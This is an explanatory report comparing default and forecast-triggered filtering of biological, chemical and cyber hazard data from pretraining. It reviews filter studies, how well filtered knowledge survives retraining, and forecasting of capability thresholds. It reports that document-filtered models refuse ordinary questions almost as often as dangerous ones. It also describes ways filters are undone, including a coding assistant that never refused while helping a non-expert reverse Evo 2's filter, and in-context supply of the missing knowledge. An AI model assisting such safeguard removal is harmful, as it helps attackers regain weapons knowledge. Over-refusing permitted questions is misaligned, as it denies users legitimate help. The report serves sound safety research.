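# Filtering hazardous data from every frontier training run, or only from runs forecast to cross a danger threshold

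## The choice and why it comes before training

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a large language model learns from a very large collection of documents, the pretraining corpus. Software runs passage after passage through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, to make its predictions of the text more accurate. Much of the corpus comes from the public internet, so alongside recipes, court judgments and computer code it contains some material on how viruses infect cells, how chemists make toxic compounds and how intruders break into networks.

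A developer can remove that material before training starts, either for every large model or only for models it expects to be dangerous. Filtering the data for every model loses some useful knowledge each time, even in models that would have been harmless anyway. If the developer filters selectively, it has to predict whether a model will be dangerous before the model exists.

### The corpus and the hazard data in it

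Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that developers collect raw data, delete duplicates, standardize the format and often filter out harmful content, and that this curation can remove dangerous knowledge. Developers have also filtered biological data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering has been the preferred safeguard for such biological models.

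Hazard data means documents or passages that teach skills useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. This definition is hard to apply. In biology, researchers often use WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that test safer knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter around WMDP's biology section. That section covers topics including virology with both medical and hostile uses, the genetic engineering of viruses, and research on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells. One question asks which vectors work in both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene therapist needs to know.

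The same overlap exists in chemistry. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) groups chemical synthesis with virology and biosecurity as fields where harmful and harmless knowledge share words and concepts, so a search for suspicious keywords cannot separate them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, guards against weapons misuse, sets aside single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent. It focuses instead on help with long, failure-prone processes that need repeated advice. By that reasoning, it is more important to filter out a troubleshooting guide than an encyclopaedia entry.

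Cyber is the field where hazardous data is hardest to separate from harmless data. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the danger as automated discovery of software flaws, writing code to exploit them, and larger-scale attacks. Texts that teach these skills include published analyses of old flaws and exercises for security staff, both of which resemble ordinary programming material. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was a general-purpose model not specifically trained for cyber tasks, and attributed any cyber skill it had to general gains in ability. If that is right, a developer could delete every document about hacking and still get a model that is fairly good at it.

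### What counts as crossing a line

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards become necessary. The threshold Anthropic applied in May 2025, CBRN-3, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in acquiring, making or using such weapons.

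"Assist" implies a comparison. Specialists use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the other resources available to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one category and cybersecurity as another, includes a comparison in its definition of the High level for biology and chemistry. That level covers help to novices beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that this leaves it unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Anthropic's use of "significantly".

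Danger thresholds also change. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the radiological and nuclear part and required "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It had a separate threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic (2026) revised again in May. In the February version, Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anyone who forecasts a crossing before a run is therefore predicting the result of a test that the developer may not have chosen, under a definition that may change before the model is finished. Treating the threshold as a sharp cutoff that a run either crosses or does not is a simplification, but the choice is hard to discuss without it.

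### The order of events in a training run

The developer decides what to leave out when it assembles the corpus, before pretraining begins. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but little refinement. In post-training, the developer refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, then connects it to tools such as web search. These later steps matter a good deal to how dangerous the final system is, because much of the recent progress in capability has come from post-training and from giving models more computation when they are used. A forecast made when the corpus is assembled therefore has to allow for the effects of this later work.

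Thorough testing for dangerous capabilities comes near the end of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, explains that the company tests several snapshots during training and makes its final judgement on the version it intends to release, taking into account the trend across snapshots. An early snapshot can give warning, but by then the model has already learned from part of the corpus. The clean remedy is to start again on filtered data, which means paying for the computing twice.

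The rule that the data decision comes first has one partial exception. Some developers finish pretraining with a shorter stage, called annealing or midtraining, in which they give extra weight to high-quality and specialised material. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), then on another 50 billion in an annealing stage. If a warning had arrived between the stages, they could still have changed only about a tenth of the data.

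Anthropic's experience in 2025 shows that a developer may still not know whether a model is dangerous when it releases it. Early that year, the company judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be below the CBRN-3 threshold but saw improvement on related tasks, so it decided to prepare stronger protections for its next, most advanced model. When it released that model, Claude Opus 4, in May, it still had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold. It applied the protections as a precaution, including separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers, and said it might return to the older protections if further tests allowed. This was a sensible response to a forecast, but it was possible only because the company can turn these protections on and off after training, which it cannot do with the contents of the training data.

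In the more recent case, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had placed earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the model as Astra and described work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment. Astra had already learned from its training data by the time OpenAI had results to act on.

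Removing the knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning, is a weaker substitute. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing methods struggle to erase harmful content fully without damaging other abilities. The suppressed knowledge can also come back. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers who can modify a model have consistently undone existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps of further training.

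A decision to filter is somewhat easier to reverse than a decision not to, because adding knowledge to a trained model is easier than removing it. A developer that regrets filtering can train the model further on the withheld documents. It can also keep them in a separate database that only trusted users can access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this for models that stay on the developer's own servers, since their filtered models could still use information supplied along with a question.

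### The two policies and their errors

Default filtering is the precautionary policy. The developer removes hazard data from every large run, whatever anybody forecasts about it.

Under forecast-triggered filtering, the developer estimates the crossing probability, *p*, before the run. This is the chance that the run would reach the threshold if it were trained on unfiltered data. The developer removes hazard data only if *p* exceeds a level set beforehand. The estimate must assume unfiltered data, because a forecast for the filtered run would already include the effect of the decision it is supposed to guide.

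For example, a hypothetical developer plans three training runs and estimates their chances of crossing the danger threshold at 2%, 15% and 60%. Under default filtering, it removes hazardous data from all three corpora. Under forecast-triggered filtering with a 10% trigger, it filters only the 15% and 60% runs. If it lowered the trigger to zero, the two policies would be the same.

Forecast-triggered filtering resembles the way developers already write their safety policies. Anthropic describes its original 2023 policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which stricter safeguards apply if a model exceeds a certain capability level. Developers can measure a finished model before choosing safeguards for its deployment, but they must decide before training whether to filter the corpus, when they have only a forecast of the model's capabilities.

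Under either policy, a run ends in one of four ways. Two more quantities help describe them. The filtering cost, *K*, is the useful capability lost by filtering plus the cost of running the filter. The avoidable loss, *L*, is the part of the expected harm from a crossing that filtering would have prevented, given the other safeguards in place.

| | Unfiltered, the run would cross the threshold | Unfiltered, the run would not cross |
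|---|---|---|
| **Developer filters** | Justified filtering: the developer pays *K* and avoids *L* | **False alarm:** the developer pays *K* and avoids no crossing |
| **Developer does not filter** | **Missed crossing:** society bears *L* | Justified restraint: neither cost arises |

Default filtering never misses a crossing, but it makes every harmless run a false alarm. Forecast-triggered filtering avoids some of those false alarms but may miss a crossing. Even in the top left cell, a filtered model may still cross the threshold, and *L* covers only the harm that the filter would have prevented. A false alarm burdens the developer and its customers, while a missed crossing may harm people who have never used the model.

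Good enough tests can reveal a missed crossing, but a false alarm leaves hardly any evidence. When a filtered model tests below the threshold, the filter may have kept it there, or the model may have stayed below it anyway. To find out which, a developer would have to train an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues trained such pairs from scratch in their experiments, but few developers would pay for a second frontier run to learn whether they had been too careful. A company that filters by default will therefore struggle to find out how often filtering was unnecessary. Missed crossings can also be hard to identify. Claude Opus 4 was released with its status unresolved, so it would be hard to place in either column of the table.

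Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, which they call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. A government can postpone its decision while evidence accumulates, but a developer about to start a run cannot, because training on the corpus as it stands is a decision not to filter.

The table also simplifies filtering to a single act, though a filter can be narrow or broad. Chen and colleagues scored each document for harmfulness and removed those above a cut-off, which they could move to trade more or less useful knowledge for safety. O'Brien and colleagues tested a strong filter that removed 9.36% of the documents in the annealing stage and a weaker one that removed 4.96%. Some treatments delete nothing, such as the special marker that *Mark, Don't Erase* places before hazardous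 sentences. A yes-or-no choice is the simplest version of the problem, and understanding it makes the intermediate options easier to judge.

The choice depends heavily on how much danger a filter removes. Let *L* be the loss from failing to filter a run that crosses the threshold. If a model can work out the missing material from what remains, or find it through a search tool, *L* is small even when the crossing is terrible, and neither policy prevents much harm. Experiments on models far smaller than today's frontier systems have found that filtering does reduce hazardous knowledge. The case for waiting on a forecast depends on how well forecasters can tell, before training, which runs would cross. If they can't separate dangerous runs from harmless ones, there is no reason to treat them differently. The choice also depends on how *L* compares with *K*, the loss from a false alarm. If *L*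 is many times *K*, even a small probability of crossing can justify filtering.

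## How a filter works and how much danger it removes

A pretraining corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers filter it with software. The software must use little enough computing power to run on every document and be accurate enough to leave most of biology, chemistry and computing in place. Companies disclose little about their filters. When O'Brien and colleagues published their study, several frontier developers had said they filtered out harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much of it, or how they had checked the result. Their study describes its biology filter in enough detail to follow step by step.

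### From keyword list to filtered corpus

The work starts with examples of what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues built a keyword list from 15,231 of the 24,453 papers collected for WMDP on subjects close to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text and to check that each had some relevance to biological risk. They kept a term only if these papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in a wider set of biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms. Many are names of viruses or laboratory materials, but a random sample also includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", which often appear in harmless medical writing.

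Software then searches every document for the listed terms. Documents with fewer than two stay in the corpus without further checks. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this stage, at almost no cost, because a word search needs only ordinary processors. In a test on labelled papers, the list caught 98% of those on hazardous subjects, but it also flagged many harmless ones. Only 58% of the papers it flagged belonged to the hazardous set, and that share fell to 44% when the test also included web pages.

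The flagged documents then go to a classifier, a small language model trained to sort text into two groups. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 198,000 documents, roughly a third of them hazardous. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but hazardous data can also appear in a lecture transcript or an exam, so they had a language model rewrite papers as transcripts and exams, and they added web pages that another model had labelled. The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen cut-off.

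Deleting documents makes the corpus smaller and less scientific, which could weaken the model in areas unrelated to weapons. For their weaker filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the share of scientific writing stayed about the same. They also repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same 550 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool, so it had as many documents as the unfiltered one. Both methods assume that the developer has enough suitable replacement text.

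O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite hazardous papers to include errors, then trained the filtered model on them, hoping it would learn the errors and become harder to retrain. This failed, and training on the false papers often raised the model's score on the hazard test, perhaps because it made the model familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

The two-stage filter, including preparing the classifier, took 0.83% as much computing as the training run. About half of that went into rewriting papers as training examples, which a developer would need to do only once. The percentage should be lower for a frontier model, because training a larger model on the same text takes more computing while classifying the text takes the same amount. Computing is therefore a small part of *K*, the filtering cost, and the useful knowledge lost with the hazardous data could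 be a much larger part.

### Moving the cut-off

Lowering a filter's cut-off removes more hazard data but also more harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs very low, at 0.0105, so they removed even documents that the classifier gave just over a 1% chance of being hazardous. They also trained a model on data filtered with a cut-off of 0.5, which removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. Their strong filter, which skips the classifier and deletes everything the keyword list flags, removed 8.42%. If the classifier's scores are roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter deleted were probably harmless.

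To measure how filtering affects a model's knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, from scratch on differently filtered corpora. They tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, which have four possible answers each, so guessing scores 25%. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, a known flaw in the test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which they compared how probable the model rated each answer, without showing it the options side by side. MMLU, the general test in the table, covers 57 school, university and professional subjects.

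| Filter | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Keyword list only, in both training stages | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Keyword list in pretraining, list and classifier in annealing | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| List and classifier in both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |

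All three filters removed much of the hazardous knowledge, with only small differences between them. The keyword list alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, while the version that used the classifier in the annealing stage lowered it by only 0.1. So the classifier kept a good deal of harmless text with hardly any loss of safety. Two of the filtered models had a higher general average than the unfiltered one, but most of that gain comes from a single reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

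These figures come from broad tests such as MMLU, which may not reveal the loss of narrow but useful knowledge, in virology for example. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests do not detect.

Choosing the classifier is also difficult. Chen and colleagues tried six methods of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared most of them by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of hazardous text a method catches with the share of its flagged text that is really hazardous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, did best with 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the task came next with 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they tried it as a second step after the small classifier. Models trained on the resulting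 corpus scored slightly higher on the hazard test than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from those in their classifier test, which a language model had written. If a classifier can score well on such a test and still produce a filter that does nothing, a developer has to train models to find out whether its filter works.

### Filtering words instead of documents

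Hazardous data often sits inside an otherwise harmless document, such as a paragraph on a toxin in a long history of medicine. A filter that works on whole documents must either delete the history or keep the paragraph. Models can learn even from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They could not afford to train models large enough to show real weapons-related abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to keep a model from learning medicine while still letting it learn biology, which overlaps with medicine much as ordinary virology overlaps with the study of biological weapons.

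To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down an existing model's internal activity into features that people can describe, such as references to drug research. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This way, a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" counts as medical, not only its last word. They used these labels to train a small classifier that uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. The classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens.

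Rathi and Radford tried two ways of treating the marked tokens. The first keeps each token in the context but doesn't train the model to predict it. The second replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it.

The researchers then varied the cut-off so that the filter caught between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained models with 521 million parameters on the filtered data. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. The stricter settings made the models worse at everything, especially medicine. A strict filter did less harm to larger models because they could learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. When the researchers flipped some labels, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the cut-off,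 but loses more harmless text.

### How much knowledge goes missing

Chen and colleagues reported that their filter reduced hazardous capability by 33%. Their unfiltered model scored 33.7% on WMDP questions and the filtered one 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 points. The larger figure comes from counting only the part of each score above the 25% that guessing would give:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

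The filtered model's advantage over guessing was thus about 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. Comparing the scores this way is reasonable, because the 25 points a model would get by guessing don't reflect what it knows. But it also magnifies small differences when the unfiltered model is weak, as this one was. If both scores were off by their 0.4-point margins in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. The filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, or harmless chemistry and biology. Results in mathematics were noisier, rising at some cut-offs and falling at others. Chen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, described the model only as medium-sized. The company later decided against relying on filtering.

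For the models of O'Brien and colleagues, the result of the same calculation depends heavily on the form of the test. The strong filter removed about 42% of the advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice questions, and all of it when the answers were rated separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, in which case the 42% figure understates how much knowledge the filter removed. Neither version of the test shows whether anyone could do more harm with the unfiltered model, because WMDP tests factual knowledge, and making a weapon also takes practical skill and the ability to carry out a long project.

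For their main result, Rathi and Radford measured how well each filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. To match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would have needed about 1/7,000 of the computing. They call this a 7,000-fold slowdown. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

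A model's predictions improve slowly as computing increases, so even a moderate difference in prediction corresponds to a huge multiple of computing. The figure of 7,000 therefore does not mean that the filtered model knew 7,000 times less medicine. The other tests also support the finding. On questions from Indian and American medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. An AI judge rated the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Some answers were fluent but wrong, and others were circular. Biology scores fell slightly, but scores in other sciences and in the humanities did not fall noticeably.

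A filtered model might also become harder to control, since it has to recognise a dangerous question to refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused held-out medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. That would be a serious nuisance for users, and it belongs in any estimate of *K*.

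Filtering works less well for toxic language than for science. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on text with the toxic material removed, and found that these models did not consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered ones. Their hypothesis, which fits the results so far, is that a filter can catch most of the small number of documents behind a precise scientific fact, but a model needs no specialised knowledge to produce insults or agree to a harmful request.

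### What happens as models grow

In experiments so far, filtering has worked better on larger models, even though they learn more from each example and could make better use of the few hazardous passages that slip through. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that the slowdown from both token and document filtering grew steadily with size.

Maiwald and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in models trained on biological data. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the amino acid sequences of proteins, and left viral proteins out of some of the training sets. A protein model learns by predicting hidden amino acids,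 much as a language model learns by predicting words.

One of their tests compares a model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 means the model ranks the mutations perfectly. From the smallest model to the largest, unfiltered models improved by 0.196 on viral proteins, while filtered models, which were trained without viruses, improved by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two kinds improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. So filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they grew, but they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. At the smaller sizes, the effect of filtering on mutation predictions was too weak to distinguish from chance.

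The filtered models also kept other harmless abilities. Their errors in predicting non-viral proteins barely changed, and on a test of protein structure the two largest filtered models did slightly better with non-viral proteins than the unfiltered ones.

Maiwald and colleagues also compared broad and narrow filters. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the corpus), while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%). At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect on viral predictions. A developer worried about *K* could therefore get much of the benefit from a very narrow filter, provided it can identify the right data. Protein databases label sequences with the virus they come from, but documents on the internet have no such labels.

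The filter's average effect hides large differences between viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the total deterioration in prediction across the virus families with enough test sequences. In the mutation test, they were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any decline. Performance on flaviviruses also appeared to drop sharply, but there were only three sets of measurements for them. Performance on the family that includes influenza hardly changed. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so they had more performance to lose there. A developer that looked only at the average could conclude that its filter worked well even if it had little effect on the viruses that matter most for *L*.

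Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. They cite a study by Roland and colleagues that found the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues work on a related method, which confines hazardous knowledge to a small set of parameters that developers can remove.

Three sets of experiments show the same trend, which makes it fairly convincing within that range. Rathi and Radford themselves say the trend might reverse beyond it, with very capable models learning a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter missed. Models that reason well could also use the science they still have to work out some of what was removed.

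### Putting the knowledge back

Someone who has a model's weights can train it further on the filtered-out material. This applies mainly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and to closed models if someone steals their weights.

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, in 10,000 steps. The models' hazard scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Models protected only by post-training methods lost their protection more than ten times sooner. Even retraining on Wikipedia articles undid those methods, but it left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged. This advantage is important because many organisations adapt open models and could accidentally remove a weaker safeguard.

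Rathi and Radford found a much smaller advantage for document filtering. In their largest models, restoring medical ability took only 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as it did after unlearning. Token removal with placeholders raised that to 13 times as much. The two studies differ in subject, model size and attack, so it is hard to say why their results for document filtering are so far apart.

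Even the more durable filters offer little protection when measured by the cost of retraining the model. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model to the level of its unfiltered counterpart with 47 to 79 US dollars' worth of computing, though the retraining slightly worsened its predictions about other proteins. They estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs would cost about 50 dollars, but that run did not fully restore the model.

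Recovery did take more retraining in the larger protein models, so it might become a real obstacle for a much larger model. The evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining relative to the computing used to train them, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a greater share of their original training text.

None of these prices includes finding the data. O'Brien and colleagues think this could be the main difficulty for an attacker, since producing WMDP's papers and questions cost more than 200,000 dollars and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. They may be right about practical knowledge of weapons, but not about viral proteins, because most of the sequences are in public databases. How long a filter stays effective therefore depends partly on whether anyone restricts access to the data the developer left out.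 Maiwald and colleagues see some hope in restricting access, since their models did not become good at one virus family by training on others.

AI tools are also reducing the skill needed to undo a filter. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a person without expertise in biology who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to reverse the data filter in the genome model Evo 2 in one weekend. The assistant never refused to help. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, considers the danger from this model low because other public biological models already outperform it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that retraining filtered models can quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases, and that a simple analysis of a filtered model's internal activity can reveal useful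 signals about viruses without any retraining.

### Supplying the knowledge with the question

A user without access to the weights can still give a filtered model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by asking each of 1,000 new biology questions twice, once on its own and once with a summary of a paper that contained the answer. With the summary, the filtered models did well because they could read and use facts they had never learned.

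A web search tool can supply such passages automatically, so this limit matters for closed models too. A developer can monitor or restrict what its own system retrieves, but it cannot do so once an open-weight model is running on someone else's computer. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, is extra training after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects. In the experiment, it stopped the models from using the summaries, but it failed when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the information. No combination of defences they tried withstood both together.

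O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did not regard search as a large danger. They reasoned that a person could find the same hazardous information by searching, so the model adds little. Co-author Stephen Casper was more optimistic in the University of Oxford's public announcement of the study (2025), saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The study does not support a claim that strong, because it tested a limited amount of retraining and had already found an attack that worked.

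In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that he was somewhat worried his paper had been too optimistic. He thought it should have stressed more that filtering is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can retrain them or supply the missing material. He also dropped the argument about search, which he said had relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. He knows how to program, but AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him a great deal. Similarly, a person who can find hazardous papers might still benefit greatly from a system that reads them, plans the work and corrects mistakes. O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

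His change of mind is persuasive because it does not depend on any new flaw in the experiments. The filtered models lack the same knowledge they lacked in 2025, but that gap now offers less protection because a capable agent can do more with documents it has only just retrieved. Filtering could still prevent a substantial part of the harm from a closed model with strict controls on search. But if a determined group has an open-weight model and the right documents, *L* may be small even though the expected harm from a crossing is large.

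### The distance to frontier models

Among studies that disclose model size and train both filtered and unfiltered models, the largest language model has 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training this model once it answered about half of the standard WMDP biology questions correctly, and they did not turn it into a chatbot or an agent. No model in these experiments was close to a capability threshold. The results show that filters can keep weak models from learning certain facts, but applying these results to a model that could help someone make a weapon requires a large extrapolation.

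In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as in the models of O'Brien and colleagues. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data before training and plans to release the weights by November 4. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the results.

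The comparison also covers more than a pretraining filter. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed the material from midtraining and from the practice tasks used in later training. The reported scores therefore cannot show how much each step contributed. If they are accurate, the combined measures cut the score by about a tenth, far less than the near-total loss of knowledge in some of the small-model tests. The filtered model still performed better on cyber tasks than Moonshot's previous one.

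## Forecasting whether a run will cross a threshold

Moonshot removed cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's corpus before anyone could test the finished model. A developer that wants to filter only its dangerous runs also has to decide before it can test the model, using an estimate of *p*, the probability that the run will cross the threshold. Researchers can often predict a planned model's score on an ordinary test to within a few points. Predicting whether the model will be dangerous is much harder, partly because developers usually describe danger in words rather than scores.

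### What a developer knows before training

Before a run starts, the developer knows roughly how large the model will be, how much text it will learn from and how much compute training will take, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, tends to fall along a smooth curve as training compute increases, a pattern known as a scaling law. A developer can therefore estimate the planned model's loss by training several small models, fitting a curve to their results and extending it to the planned size.

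Loss measures only text prediction, so the developer still has to connect it to a skill. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left loss out and predicted test scores directly from compute. Working at Apple, they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that one formula described scores on 12 common tests well:

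−log(*Q*) = *A* / *C*^α

*Q* is the share of questions a model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. *C* is the training compute, and *A* and α are constants the researchers fitted separately for each test. As *C* grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and *Q* approaches 1, a perfect score. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions missed by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on the test with the largest error, a set of school maths problems.

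Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of its compute. But *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, on the benchmark it examined, forecasts were useful when the small models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, and unreliable below that.

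These successes also depend on the choice of test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend or even fell as models grew. Hazard test results are especially likely to be hard to predict because small models often do no better than chance. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) cites research claiming that nobody can reliably predict performance on a task until some model beats random guessing. A developer can train small models on unfiltered text, as the definition of *p* requires, and still learn nothing if they all score at chance.

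Scores from the developer's existing models help forecast whether a new run will cross a threshold. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nova Premier answered 84% of WMDP's biology questions and 66% of its chemistry questions correctly, 2 and 3 percentage points more than a related model, Nova Pro. Nova Premier also knew more about cybersecurity but did no better in practice hacking exercises. A comparison like this gives the forecaster a baseline and a rough estimate of how much the next model will improve. If the developer filtered the earlier model's training data, though, that model's score is too low a baseline for forecasting the score of a model trained on unfiltered data.

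The developer can also look at industry trends and ask experts for their judgement. These sources can reflect new training methods that the developer's small runs do not include. However, they usually concern the best model anyone will have by some date, which may be quite different from the model this developer is about to train.

### From general ability to a test score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) uses a two-step method that needs only public information. The method first predicts how capable the best models will be in general, then converts that prediction into a score on a particular test.

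To measure general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. The researchers took the models that were the best available at release and fitted a straight line to their ratings over time. Extending the line gives a predicted rating for a model released on a future date.

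They then fitted an S-shaped curve between ratings and scores on the test of interest. An S-curve suits test scores because they must stay between 0% and 100%, so they rise slowly near both ends and faster in the middle. For this step they used all the models they had, assuming that general ability relates to test scores in the same way for leading and ordinary models.

A developer can use the line and the S-curve to get from a date to a predicted score without training anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best current model is rated 1,400 and the line reaches 1,500 by the time the planned model is ready. If models rated 1,400 score about 40 on a hazard test, the S-curve might give a score of 60 at 1,500.

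To check the method, Pimpale and colleagues fitted the curves to the older models in a set of 38 and predicted the scores of the newer ones. They started from either training compute or release date, and tried different intermediate steps. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage points, averaged over six general tests of skills such as maths and science.

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
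|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined score on other tests | 10.5 | 8.2 |

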